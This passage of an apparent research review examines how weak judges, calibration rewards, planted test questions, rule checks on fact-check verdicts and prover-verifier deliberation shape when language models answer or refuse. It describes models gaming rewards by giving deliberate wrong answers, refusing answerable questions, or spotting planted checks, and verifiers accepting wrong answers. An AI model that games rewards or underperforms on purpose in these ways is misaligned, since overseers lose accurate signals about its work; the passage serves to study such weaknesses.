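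In either case, the reward gave the model no incentive to answer. Sahoo and Shenk prove that never committing to an answer is an optimal policy if a response can have the same surface features with or without one. Among other remedies, they suggest adding a reward for correctness, which would have to be large because a bare "Answer: Yes" scored about −1.1 and a typical response late in training scored about 1.0. They also suggest penalizing every response without a "Yes" or "No". This needs no answer key, but it would also penalize justified refusals if some questions had no supported answer.

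Rewards for stated confidence can also encourage evasion. *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration* (Tan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) studies rewards that depend on whether an answer is right and on the confidence *c* that the model reports. One such reward is ln *c* for a correct answer and ln(1 − *c*) for a wrong one. A model that has a 70% chance of being right and reports 70% confidence averages −0.61. If it deliberately gives a wrong answer and reports 1% confidence, it scores −0.01. Where refusals count as wrong answers, it could get the same score by refusing a question it can answer and reporting 1% confidence.

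A different formula removes this incentive. If a correct answer earns 1 − (1 − *c*)² and a wrong one earns −*c*², the honest model averages 0.49 and a deliberate error earns slightly less than zero. Tan and colleagues found that models learned to game badly designed rewards on some ordinary datasets, while rewards that met their conditions were resistant to gaming.

### Planting questions of known status

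An overseer who can't label real questions may still be able to construct questions whose labels are known and mix them into the training data. A program scores these planted questions, and the judge scores the rest.

Suppose that 10% of the questions are planted, that planted and ordinary questions are equally likely to lack a supported answer, and that the model can't tell which are planted. The weighted averages of the payoff model's values for the perfect and weak judges are then *A* − *f* = 0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.62 and *r* − *b* = 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.28. The threshold for refusing falls from *u* = 0.75 to 0.62/0.90, or about 0.69. If half of the questions are planted, it falls to 0.54. A modest share of planted questions therefore lowers the threshold slightly but does not make up for a weak judge.

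The benefit disappears if the model learns to recognize planted questions, because it can then refuse those and follow the judge's preferences on the rest. Some edited problems are easy to spot, such as one that says the hands of a clock form an angle and then asks, "What is the previous angle?" Shi and colleagues have some evidence that their models learned more than the quirks of such edits, since the three larger models refused 79% to 85% of the word problems that people had labeled unanswerable. But they scored every training problem against a known label, so they did not test a mixture where a weak judge scores most questions.

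Planted questions must include answerable ones, or a blanket refusal would get a perfect score. Zong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *I-CALM*, use a test that could help an overseer interpret refusals on them. Whenever a model declines a factual question, they ask it for its best guess. They then calculate

*J* = (share of wrong answers withheld) + (share of right answers given) − 1.

A model that refuses every question withholds all its wrong answers but gives no right ones, so *J* = 0. A model that refuses exactly when its answer would be wrong has *J* = 1. When prompted to say "I don't know" if it was uncertain, GPT-5 mini withheld 88% of its wrong answers but gave only 47% of its right ones, so *J* was about 0.35. With the same prompt, a small Llama model answered only 0.2% of the questions.

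This test needs an answer key, and it measures what the model knows rather than whether the evidence supports an answer. In the P&G case, a model could decline because the passages name nobody, then correctly guess Shailesh Jejurikar from memory. Its refusal would count as needless even though it was justified. Zong and colleagues changed only the prompt and did not train the models. If the guesses affected a training reward, a model could also learn to guess badly after a needless refusal.

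### Requiring a passage behind each verdict

A developer can also try to make the judge's verdicts more reliable. In their study of where fact-checking errors arise, Pavlíček and colleagues had the judge label each passage as supporting or refuting the claim, with a confidence score. A program then changed the verdict to "not enough information" if it broke any of several rules. A verdict of "supported" or "refuted" needed at least one passage that the judge had labelled the same way with a confidence of at least 0.6. "Supported" also required the judge to report that the evidence covered the whole claim, and "conflicting" required passages on both sides. If the claim reported what somebody had said, the passages also had to establish who said it and when.

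The table shows how many right and wrong verdicts the program replaced, going by the datasets' labels.

| Setting | Right verdicts replaced | Wrong verdicts replaced |
|---|---|---|
| One judge, small stores of annotated evidence, 293 claims | 10 | 14 |
| The same judge, full source collections, 293 claims | 20 | 17 |
| Ten judges, identical packets, 293 claims each | 57 | 57 |

With the small stores, five of the 14 wrong verdicts became right, because only those five claims lacked enough evidence. For the other nine, the program replaced one wrong verdict with another. That could still help an overseer who mainly wants to avoid false endorsements. But the rules also blocked sound verdicts, and on the 100 AVeriTeC claims they reduced correct verdicts from 71 to 65.

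The check on reported statements caused much of this damage. It replaced ten verdicts, seven of which had been right. In one case, the program applied the check only because it mistook "states" for a verb in the claim "35% of revenue goes to states".

Other replacements followed slips by the judge. One claim was that Labor Day could not honor workers' contributions. The judge found a passage saying that it does, labelled the passage as refuting the claim, and reasoned that the claim was false, but entered "supported" as its verdict. The program changed this to "not enough information". In 27 replacements across the ten judges, every passage label the judge was confident about contradicted its verdict. In 19 of these, the labels pointed to the correct verdict, so a rule that followed the labels would have done better than one that could only answer "not enough information".

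The rules depend on how the judge reads each passage. If the judge labels an irrelevant passage as support, the verdict passes, so these rules have the same weakness as the Tribunal's quotation check. They also did not make the system cautious when it had plenty of related text. They were in force in the search of all of Wikipedia described earlier, where 48 of the 65 claims labelled as lacking enough information still ended as "supported" or "refuted".

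### Questioning the answer before accepting it

Prover-verifier deliberation tests the argument for an answer instead of the answer's citations. In *Trust but Verify* (Sedoc, Zhang and Foster, 2026), one model, the prover, chooses an answer and defends it with three to five claims that a judge can check separately. A second model, the verifier, can accept the argument, reject it or challenge its weakest claim. After a challenge, the prover must defend that claim and may change its answer. The system treats an answer as reliable only if the verifier accepts it and the prover has never changed it. It can withhold other answers or send them to a stronger model or a person.

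The table shows results on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions, and on 513 questions from Humanity's Last Exam, which covers expert knowledge in many fields. "Accepted" means accepted without a change of answer. The last two columns are calculated from the published rates.

| Prover / verifier | Test | Answers accepted | Accepted answers that were right | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
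|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 / GPT-5.4-mini | GPQA Diamond | 43% | 97.6% | 54% | 5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 / Haiku 4.5 | GPQA Diamond | 77% | 84.2% | 84% | 52% |
| GPT-5.5 / Gemini 3.1 Pro | Humanity's Last Exam | 52% | 59.0% | 67% | 39% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 / Haiku 4.5 | Humanity's Last Exam | 31% | 15.2% | 23% | 33% |

The GPT-5.4 pair comes close to what an overseer would want, since the smaller model accepted very few wrong answers, but it also rejected almost half of the right ones. Haiku accepted about half of Sonnet's wrong answers on GPQA Diamond. Sedoc and colleagues got better results from Sonnet with a simpler method, sampling eight answers to each question and keeping an answer only when all eight agreed. This kept answers to 72% of the questions, and 91.5% of those answers were right. Deliberation needed only about three model calls per question, compared with eight for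 sampling. A stricter version of deliberation, in which the verifier always issues at least one challenge, needed about six calls and rejected eight of the 12 wrong answers on which all eight samples had agreed.

On Humanity's Last Exam, Haiku accepted a larger share of Sonnet's wrong answers than of its right ones. Sedoc and colleagues suggest that Haiku challenged claims it partly understood and accepted those it couldn't evaluate at all. Using such verdicts as a training reward would do harm. In the mathematical model of Rad and colleagues, wrong answers come to dominate whenever the grader approves them more often than right ones. To detect this pattern, an overseer would need to plant questions with known answers. Sedoc and colleagues describe it as a warning sign that requires no answer key, but they could calculate it only because they knew which answers were right.

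The verifier must therefore know enough to ask a useful question and to recognize a bad reply. Every question in these tests was multiple-choice and had a correct answer, so the prover never argued that the evidence did not settle the question. To defend a refusal in the P&G case, it would have to claim that no passage names the CEO, and the verifier would have to find any passage that does. Sedoc and colleagues also assumed an honest prover and did no training, so their results don't show how often a verifier would accept bad arguments from a prover that had learned what the verifier accepts.
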